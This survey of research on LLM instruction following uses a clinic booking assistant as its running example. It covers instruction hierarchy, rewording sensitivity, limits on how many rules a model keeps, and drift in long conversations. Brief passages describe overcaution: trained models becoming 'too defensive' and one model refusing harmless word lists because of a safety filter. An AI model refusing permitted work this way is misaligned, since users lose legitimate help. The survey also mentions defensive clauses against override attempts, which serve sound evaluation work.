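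Models also followed some rules more reliably than others. When users challenged the system prompt, models kept to its limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time on average, which is encouraging for the clinic's ban on medical advice. They obeyed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, but obeyed a ban on one particular tool, which is closer to rule 5, 89.5% of the time. With tool results, the models protected private information fairly well (80.3%) but often let the returned text change the language or format of their answers (49.8%).

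Firmer wording helped. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses to a system rule, including one that told the model to ignore attempts to override it, the average failure rate on direct requests to break the rule fell from 21.7% to 6.8%. The receptionist could similarly add "even if the patient asks you not to" to rule 5. IHEval's paragraph about priorities had brought little benefit, perhaps because it described the order in general terms and didn't strengthen a particular rule, or because the models tested were older. A warning about tool results also helped on average, but the effect depended heavily on the model. With the most detailed warning, Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

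### When whole tasks conflict

The patient who wants to skip the confirmation still wants the assistant to do its job, but her request conflicts with a *constraint*, a limit on how it does that job. A patient who asks it to forget about appointments and write a school essay is proposing a different *goal*. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in a similar training set from NVIDIA.

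A dataset published in October 2026 contains 9,544 such conflicts, built from 99 text-processing instructions. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap capital and small letters in the system message. Each instruction applies to the text of the other. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. A program can compute both the right answer and the wrong one.

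Six recent models gave exactly the right answer in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases, but these scores make the models look worse at prioritising instructions than they are. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest score, but in 97.5% of the failures that Chen and colleagues analysed, it had chosen the right task and then made a mistake in carrying it out. The larger models in the analysis failed in the same way. IH-Challenge's first principle, that tasks should be easy apart from the conflict, guards against mistaking such errors for failures to prioritise.

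Chen and colleagues trained models on these conflicts and measured each model's score under conflict as a percentage of its score without one, using four existing benchmarks that included IHEval and IH-Benchmark. Training raised this figure by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, with little change in their general abilities. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered a question in a French text that it was supposed to translate into Korean. Afterwards, it translated the question along with the rest. Adding the new conflicts to part of NVIDIA's data improved results by 18.0 and 10.5 points over using that part alone, so the models learned something from the new conflicts that they had not learned from the existing examples.

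Chen and colleagues didn't test the trained models against people or programs that adapt their messages to get past the models' defenses. In a few cases the models also did better when instructions conflicted than when they didn't, a sign that they had become too defensive. The training data therefore needs ordinary requests as well as conflicts, so that a model still answers in Spanish when a patient simply asks it to.

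## How rewording a prompt changes the result

Suppose the receptionist rewrites rule 5 of the clinic's prompt, "Always confirm with the patient before cancelling an appointment", as "Before you cancel an appointment, always check with the patient." Most people would read this as the same rule. If the assistant then cancels without asking, the new wording may not be the cause. The model samples its tokens at random and might have made the same mistake with the old wording. The receptionist may also have changed the form of the prompt, for example by adding a blank line. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to separate it from the effects of sampling and form.

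### Sampling or wording?

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of resampling and rewording. They gave four models seven versions of each question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and collected five answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording caused more disagreement than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the remaining one, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

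Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can give different answers. Repeated runs differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, because the systems that run the models don't calculate in exactly the same way every time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in output on creative tasks to repeated sampling of the same prompt. Trying two wordings once each therefore doesn't show which is better.

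### Separators and spacing

In the best-known early result, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompts. The 76-point gap was the most extreme case, but it persuaded many researchers that a score from a single prompt format means little. Sadrieh (2026) reviews this and later work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

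*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best and worst characters were 16 to 29 points apart for four openly available models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark, but it scored between 61% and 79% with 28 of the 30 characters, so that gap exaggerates how much the choice usually mattered. The effect was smaller on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where the same changes moved the openly available models' scores by only 2 to 10 points.

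Separators seem to affect what the model attends to. When Llama-3.1-8B looked up an entry in a list, separating the entries with line breaks instead of spaces raised its attention to the correct entry by 25%. Adding one sentence to the prompt that specified the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%.

### How much is due to the scoring?

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A common method compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. If a prompt makes the model likely to start with "The correct answer is", those probabilities may poorly predict the answer it would have given. Other methods search the output for a fixed pattern and miss correct answers written in another form.

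Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored answers by comparing letter probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Su and colleagues used letter probabilities for the openly available models and pattern matching for GPT-4o, so rigid scoring may explain much of their result too. For a supplier, though, an answer in the wrong form can be a real failure, because software that expects the tag "1" may reject "Tag: 1 (urgent)" even though a person would accept it.

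The scoring explains less of the variation on individual questions. When Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers, the verdict was the same for all 12 templates on only 73% of questions. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Marking errors could account for part of the disagreement, since a 1% error rate would break the agreement on about 11% of questions. Even allowing for that, many answers changed between right and wrong while the average stayed almost the same.

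Average accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant statements to puzzles about who is in front of whom turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. The same tests suggest that wording matters more than order for some newer models. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

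Several results that suggest rewording has little effect are also based on averages. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rephrasing an agent's rules for using its tools changed its accuracy by at most 1.95 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instead compared individual labels. A model sorted 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them, using three rewordings of the original system prompt. Its labels matched the original ones on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. If the clinic's message tags changed at the same rate, rewording the instructions could change 11 to 16 tags in every hundred, although sampling might account for some of those changes.

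A language model used as a judge also works from a prompt, so rewording that prompt can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this effect. Hua and colleagues, however, checked their judge against people and a second model and found close agreement.

### Answers gained and lost

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured gains and losses separately. They used about 20 rewordings of each problem and calculated two limits around the usual score:

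*best* = *usual score* + *share of problems that at least one rewording rescues*

*worst* = *usual score* − *share of problems that at least one rewording breaks*

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a best figure of 99.2% and a worst of 38.2%. Even a model that rarely fails can have a low worst figure, because failing just one of about 20 versions of a problem counts against it. A model that failed each version independently 5% of the time would pass all 20 on only 36% of problems.

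Across the eight models, the damage depended heavily on the type of change. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when extra blank space was added. No people checked that the rewordings kept their meaning, and a series of questions is arguably a different task. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, but this is partly arithmetic, since a model that already scores 93% can gain at most seven points. More worryingly, the models lost 18.5% of the correct answers in which they had been most confident, so a supplier can't rely on a model's confidence to identify which answers will stay correct when the wording changes.

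Rewording a patient's case can change a model's diagnosis. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. From the original text, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary, it still got the diagnosis right but ignored the required output format. With different sentence structure, it chose fluid in the lungs instead. In earlier studies that Alkaeed cites, reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%, and adding irrelevant sentences lowered LLaMA2-7B's performance by 20% and Mistral's by 38%. Spelling mistakes had little effect. All these models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a clinic would see today.

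### IFEval++

The clinic's rules are instructions, and IFEval++ is the most thorough test of how well models follow reworded instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds it from the 541 prompts of IFEval, the earlier test of instructions that a program can check. IFEval++ adds nine related prompts to each original, three of each kind below. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

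- **Rephrasing:** the prompt asks for the same post and the same minimum length in other words.
- **Added requirement:** the prompt also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the length.
- **Changed requirement or task:** the prompt asks for around 450 words, and the program checks the new length.

The measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of cases in which the model passes all *k* versions. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, none of them among today's leading ones. The table shows results for four of them, in percent. Each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with three related ones.

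| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With added requirements | With changed requirements or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 did best, but its score fell by 17.5 percentage points, or 18.3% of the original. It passed the original prompt in about 519 cases and all ten versions in about 424. In the other 95, it passed the original but failed at least one closely related version.

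GPT-5 may fail fewer than 18% of reworded prompts, because if it passed each version 97.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 78.4% of the time. A receptionist who writes one version of a rule can therefore expect a success rate closer to the original score. But a successful test of that version is weak evidence that the next edit will work. Patients' messages are also part of the prompt, and patients word their requests differently, so over a few months the assistant is likely to receive some versions that fail.

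Rephrasing alone caused the smallest drop, 5.5 points for GPT-5. The other two kinds of change alter what the prompt asks for, even if only slightly. Random sampling can also cause a large drop, even when the prompt stays the same. Dong and colleagues had four models answer each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten runs in 85.6% of cases, and its drop was about a third as large as the one in the table. For three smaller Qwen models, the drop was just over half as large as the drop from the related prompts.

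Even a very small change to a number in an instruction can matter. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. Limits of "around" a given length were even harder. In the main test, GPT-5's score on word counts fell only from 96% to 88%, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%. If the receptionist raises the limit in rule 8 from 80 words to 90, the supplier should test the prompt again.

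### What helps

The largest measured gains came from generating several answers and using a program to pick one that passes. With three attempts at each prompt, Qwen3-4B's score on all ten versions rose from 52.5% to above Llama-3.3-70B's 71.0%. Gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. The clinic's supplier could use this method for the word limit, but not for the ban on medical advice, which no short program can check.

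Varying the wording between attempts also helps when there is a reliable way to check the answers. Faghih and colleagues found that five attempts with five wordings were 1.1 to 9.7 points more likely to include a correct answer than five attempts with one wording. Without a check, consistency matters more, as when a calendar acts on the first request it receives. In a test of requests to software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same average score across wordings. But GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to get all five wordings right, while Qwen3-1.7B was 6.8 points more likely to get at least one right.

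Training on varied prompts can also help. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new variations of the IFEval prompts, and its score on all ten versions rose from 34.8% to above 45%. Training on a general set of instructions lowered the score slightly. The gain may not extend to other kinds of instruction, because the training and test prompts came from the same originals.

Sadrieh studied why such training often falls short. Different phrasings of a task can pull a weight in opposite directions, and this happened to 57% of the weights. Suppose three phrasings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4. Ordinary training averages these to about +0.3, so the weight barely changes. Sadrieh adapted a technique that averages only the changes in the majority direction, which gives +2.5 here. When training could adjust all of a model's weights, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings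 on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Adding more phrasings to the training data raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation.

The receptionist can't retrain the model, and searching for the perfect wording has limited value. In Sadrieh's tests, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the combination of phrasing and example, so a phrasing that helped with one example could hurt with another. Testing each rule with several differently worded patient messages is more useful. In Thakur and colleagues' experiments, one rewording exposed 30% of the problems whose answers could change, five exposed 74%, and ten exposed 93%.

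## How many instructions a model can follow at once

Testing the clinic's rules one at a time doesn't show how often the assistant keeps all of them. Suppose the receptionist has added two rules to the original eight, and the assistant keeps each of the ten in 99% of conversations. If the rules fail independently of one another, the chance of keeping all ten is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If the assistant broke each of its ten rules in ten out of a thousand conversations, it would break at least one rule in about 96 of them, because different rules mostly fail in different conversations. The total could range from ten, if all the rules always failed together, to a hundred, if no two ever did.

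| Each rule kept | All ten kept | Rules needed to push success below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 693 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 69 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 14 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 7 |

The table assumes that adding a rule leaves the others unaffected. In practice, models also keep each rule less often as the list grows.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both effects on 15 models. The test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of rule, such as writing an exact number of words, putting sentences in alphabetical order or avoiding a certain letter. Each prompt asks for a short text and adds one to 12 rules in random order. Software rejects combinations that no text could satisfy, such as three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. A program checks whether the text follows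 each rule, and it ran about 370,000 checks in the study.

Averaged over the models, the share of rules kept when a prompt contained *k* of them closely followed

*rate*(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

Each extra rule therefore cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to 12 rules were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight rules, the models followed about 41% of the individual rules, but only 5.7% of answers followed all eight. The rules in the longer lists were no harder on average than those in the shorter ones.

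The table shows the percentage of individual rules that five of the models followed. The last column gives the number of rules at which fewer than half of a model's answers followed every rule.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
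| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Some of these failures have little to do with the number of rules. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384, and a higher limit also raised DeepSeek's threshold from three rules to five. Gemini left out the required tags around its answer more than half the time, so the program often checked Gemini's reasoning along with the answer.

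### Why some rules fail first

Relative to its initial level, the success rate fell twice as fast for structural rules, such as exact counts of words or sentences, as for rules about particular words or letters. With eight or more rules in the prompt, the models avoided a forbidden word 87.4% of the time. They met an exact word count in at most 15% of cases across all the prompts.

A model can include a required word by making one choice, and nothing it writes later undoes that. An exact word count depends on every word in the answer, so the model has to keep count until the end, and any words it adds to satisfy another rule change the total. Vasileva looked for this difference by comparing partial scores, which give credit for near misses, with pass rates. A text of 48 words fails a target of 50 but earns a partial score of 96%. When told never to repeat a word, models averaged a partial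 score of 78.6% but passed only 28.4% of the time. Compliance tended to decay fastest for rules with a wide gap between the two figures, with a correlation of 0.58.

The rule to avoid a particular letter doesn't fit this explanation. It also takes attention throughout the answer, yet models followed it almost as often in a long list of rules as on its own. When they broke it, they usually did so in the first fifth of the text.

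The clinic's ban on quoting prices is similar to forbidding a word, while its 80-word limit is structural. The limit should still be much easier to follow than an exact word count, because the model can stay well under it with a 50-word reply.

### Planning, checking and retrying

Vasileva tested three models with a prompt that asked them to plan before writing and an equally long prompt that didn't. At eight rules, the fitted curves give 63.9% of rules kept when the models were asked to plan and 64.0% when they weren't. Two of the models wrote a plan every time they were asked, so they were following the request.

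One failure suggests that planning doesn't help because the errors come from carrying out an instruction rather than interpreting it. Claude 4.7 Opus had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected its mistakes, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two pairs were each off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

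When models checked and revised their own answers in a second pass, the share of fully correct answers rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also found that revising answers afterwards brought modest gains of up to 7 points with two rules and up to 4 with ten.

Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt followed every rule. With independent attempts, a model with a 20% chance of success on each would succeed at least once 67% of the time. The largest gains from the extra attempts were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if attempts were independent. The five answers to a prompt were almost always different, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too.

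### Are the failures independent?

The model followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers, about 75 times the 0.08% expected if each rule independently had a 40.7% chance of being followed. This conflicts with Vasileva's conclusion that rules fail almost independently within an answer, which she based on an average correlation of only 0.067 between the failures of two rules.

Averaging over unequal models produces part of this gap. If one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another keeps each rule 2% of the time, their average is 41%. The first keeps all eight rules 16.8% of the time and the second practically never, so their average success is 8.4%, far above the 0.08% expected from a single model that keeps each rule 41% of the time. Calculating success separately for each of the 15 real models, from its own rate at eight rules, gives an average of 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters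 of that.

The rise from 1.5% to 5.7% needs another explanation, most likely that failures cluster in certain answers. When given six rules, GPT-5.5 kept 85.8% of individual rules. If failures were independent, it would have kept all six in 40% of answers, but it did so in at least 50%. A refusal or an answer cut off by the token limit breaks many rules at once, and a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number. Weak correlations between failures also add up, because eight rules form 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard model of correlated trials (the beta-binomial) would raise the 0.08% to about 0.5%.

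Differences between rules can also widen the gap if the easy rules tend to appear in the same prompts. In a single fixed prompt like the clinic's, they have the opposite effect, as an earlier pair of tests shows. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built ManyIFEval by attaching one to ten compatible rules to the same 216 writing tasks. The models are all old, but the results are a good test of the arithmetic. The table gives percentages.

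| Model | One rule, alone | Each rule, among ten | Predicted for all ten | Observed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98 | 82 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 6 | 2 |

The prediction is the second column of figures raised to the tenth power. It works well, but would be much less accurate with the first column. When Harada and colleagues multiplied success rates measured one rule at a time, their predictions for ten rules were off by 34 points on average, compared with 2 points when they used rates measured among ten rules. Reasoning helped in this test, with o3-mini keeping all ten rules 53% of the time at low reasoning effort and 78% at high. The plans requested in Vasileva's test did not help.

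The second test asked for computer code that followed up to six style rules. When given all six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the individual rules. If each rule had an independent 80% chance of being followed, the model would have followed all six about 26% of the time, but it did so only 1% of the time. It obeyed a limit of 79 characters per line in 97% of cases when that was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. Since the model can't follow all six rules more often than it follows any one of them, the line limit alone kept the rate for all six to at most 2%.

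The clinic's supplier should therefore measure how often the model follows each rule with the whole prompt in place, and work first on the rule it follows least. Where possible, a program rather than a model should check the answers. With ten rules, GPT-4o judged 65.7% of answers fully correct, when only 21.3% were.

### From ten rules to five thousand

Other tests put the limit far higher. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. Their test, IFScale, measures the share of those words that appear in the report. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues found three patterns of decline, which Kutomanov (2026) describes in *Instruction Capacity*. Some models, including o3, were almost perfect up to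 a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models were reaching 100% at 500 words, so Arize made the test much longer. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Past 5,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused long lists because certain combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter.

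*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) tested five models by asking them to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. The main measure was the percentage of essays that followed every rule. The table shows this percentage for each model at each number of rules, based on 160 essays in each case.

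| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

No model wrote an essay that followed every rule when given 120 or 160 rules. The models may still have followed most of them, since a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its essays.

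Eliav presented the rules as plain text, flowing prose, a table and Markdown. No layout prevented the collapse, and none was best for every model. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had about as much effect as changing the layout. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini.

A second experiment kept the layouts but replaced the rules with reference material about a fictional universe, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. The models recalled facts almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku answered 38.3% of questions correctly from plain text and at least 81.7% from each of the other layouts. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 did better with plain text (86.7%) than with Markdown or prose (66.7%). No model made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing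 from the text. Near the limit of their context windows, the models often declined to answer even when the answer was in the text. A clinic that pastes a long handbook into the prompt should therefore test the handbook's layout on the model it uses.

### Why the limits differ so much

| Test | Rules | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | 1 to 12, many structural | All kept | GPT-5.5 below 50% at 7 |
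| ManyIFEval | 1 to 10, mixed | All kept | o3-mini 78% at 10 |
| Eliav's essays | 10 to 160, mostly about words | All kept | Sonnet 5 at 23.8% with 40, none with 80 |
| IFScale, 2025 | 10 to 500 required words | Share kept | Best model 68% at 500 |
| Arize's version of IFScale | Over 5,000 required words | Share kept | GPT-5.5 99% at 5,000 |

This table lists two limits for GPT-5.5, one of seven rules and one above 5,000. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would fail a test that required them all. The kind of rule also matters, because required words are among the easiest rules to keep in a long list. Vasileva notes that a limit of five or six rules is close to estimates of human short-term memory, but doesn't claim that the causes are the same. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, given how widely the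 results vary.

Kutomanov tried to define a standard unit of load for comparing models. In the test, each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program can check the result at every position. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. It could handle only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing, so a model's capacity depends on how often it has to apply the rules, even when the rules are identical.

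### Artificial rules and the clinic's rules

Tests that rely on short programs can include unrealistic rules, such as putting sentences in alphabetical order, which nobody asks of a booking assistant. They also have to leave out rules about tone, accuracy or medical advice. Even when an answer passes, it may not do what the rule intended. Of the answers that passed Vasileva's rule about including blocks of code, 82.4% contained empty blocks.

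The clinic's rules are easier to follow in one respect, because most of them apply only sometimes. The emergency rule doesn't apply to a request to move a check-up, for example, so a typical reply might have to satisfy three or four rules rather than ten. But the model also has to identify which rules apply, and in a conversation with six replies, it could make a mistake in any of them.

Real rules can also conflict, whereas Vasileva and Harada and colleagues chose compatible ones. Elder and colleagues found that growing tension between rules is an important reason why models do worse with longer lists. For example, warning a patient about heavy bleeding, asking for a name and date of birth, and listing the free times may not all fit into 80 words. When Vasileva tested rules that couldn't all be kept, the models had consistent preferences. When told to avoid a letter and also to use a word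 containing it, they nearly always used the word. The receptionist would do better to state which rule takes priority than to rely on the model's preferences.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications. Models generally did worse as the instructions grew longer or contained more constraints, and according to Kutomanov's review, even the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Newer models seem to cope better with rules that apply to different parts of a task. *LIFT* (October 2026) tested documents in which each section had its own rules. With each increase in the number of rules per section, GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%, GPT-5.5 lost 1.5%, and Kimi K3 lost almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than GPT-5.5, was also only mildly affected. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

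Both Eliav and *AGENTIF* suggest splitting a long list of rules across several smaller tasks, though Eliav leaves testing this to future work. For the clinic, moving rules into code is a safer choice. If the supplier's software enforces the free times, the confirmation before cancelling and the word limit, the model has seven rules to follow instead of ten. If it follows each rule in 99% of conversations, the number with a broken rule falls from 96 to 68 per thousand.

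## How instructions are lost in long conversations and tasks

Even when the list of rules is short, a model can follow a rule at the start of a conversation and break it later. Sometimes the model guesses at details it doesn't have yet and then sticks to the guess. Sometimes newer text outweighs an older instruction that is still in the prompt. When the history no longer fits in the context window, the software may replace it with a summary that leaves the instruction out.

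### Guessing too early

In one school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If someone types the problem over several messages and mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours". It then has to detect its mistake and start again.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split about 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks from maths to programming and summarising. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Over more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instruction at once, even though they could answer several times in a conversation and only their best answer counted. When a single message listed all the pieces,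 the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the change in wording explains little of the drop.

To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. They calculated two figures for each instruction from the scores, which run from 0 to 100:

*aptitude* = 90th percentile of the scores

*unreliability* = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

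Aptitude is close to the model's best result on a task, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad results. Suppose two models each try ten tasks ten times and succeed in 60 of the 100 attempts. The first model solves six tasks every time and never solves the remaining four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its average unreliability is 0. The second solves nine tasks six or seven times out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its average aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

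Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an unreliability of around 30, because one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Early guesses seem to be a large part of the problem. In the programming and maths conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but correct programs from the split conversations were also 27% longer than those from full instructions, a sign that they contained leftover guesses. Two models that translated a document a few sentences at a time did about as well as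 when they had it all at once, probably because new sentences didn't change the translation of the old ones.

### A mismatch of intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They regard early guesses as a sensible result of training models to be helpful, and blame the failures on a gap between what users mean and what models infer. They split the chance of a given answer into two parts:

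*P*(answer | conversation) = Σ over possible meanings *P*(answer | meaning) × *P*(meaning | conversation)

The first factor is how well the model performs a clearly stated task, and the second is how well it infers what the user wants. To improve the second, Liu and colleagues added a "mediator", a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the main model answers. The mediator uses short guidelines that another model derived from earlier failures. The table gives average scores on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks.

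| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The problem therefore persisted in models newer than those Laban and colleagues tested, including a reasoning model. If GPT-5.2 failed whenever it misinterpreted the request, its scores imply that it interpreted the request correctly only about 52% of the time.

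The mediator's gains fit this explanation, but Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. In these tests, however, the user has revealed every piece by the end. Training can also help a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) taught five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to wait for missing details and then answer as they would have if everything had arrived in one message. On maths problems given in pieces, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message scores. Both groups' results suggest that the models have the skill but act on an incomplete reading of the task.

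### Newer text and older rules

In one of Laban and colleagues' tasks, models drew more on the newest and first parts of a conversation than on the parts just after the first. The user handed over documents in batches and asked for an updated summary each time. After eight batches, 20% of the citations were to the newest batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third. Rules about what not to do may be especially vulnerable. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage, who found that such rules weakened as conversations got longer and attributed this to diluted attention.

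Dilution could happen because an attention head's shares add up to 1, so each new token takes some attention away from the old rule. Suppose a head scores one token of the rule 3 points higher than every other token. After softmax, that token gets 17% of the head's attention when there are 100 other tokens, but only 0.2% when there are 10,000. Training can offset this by raising the head's scores for relevant text further, so dilution makes forgetting more likely but not inevitable.

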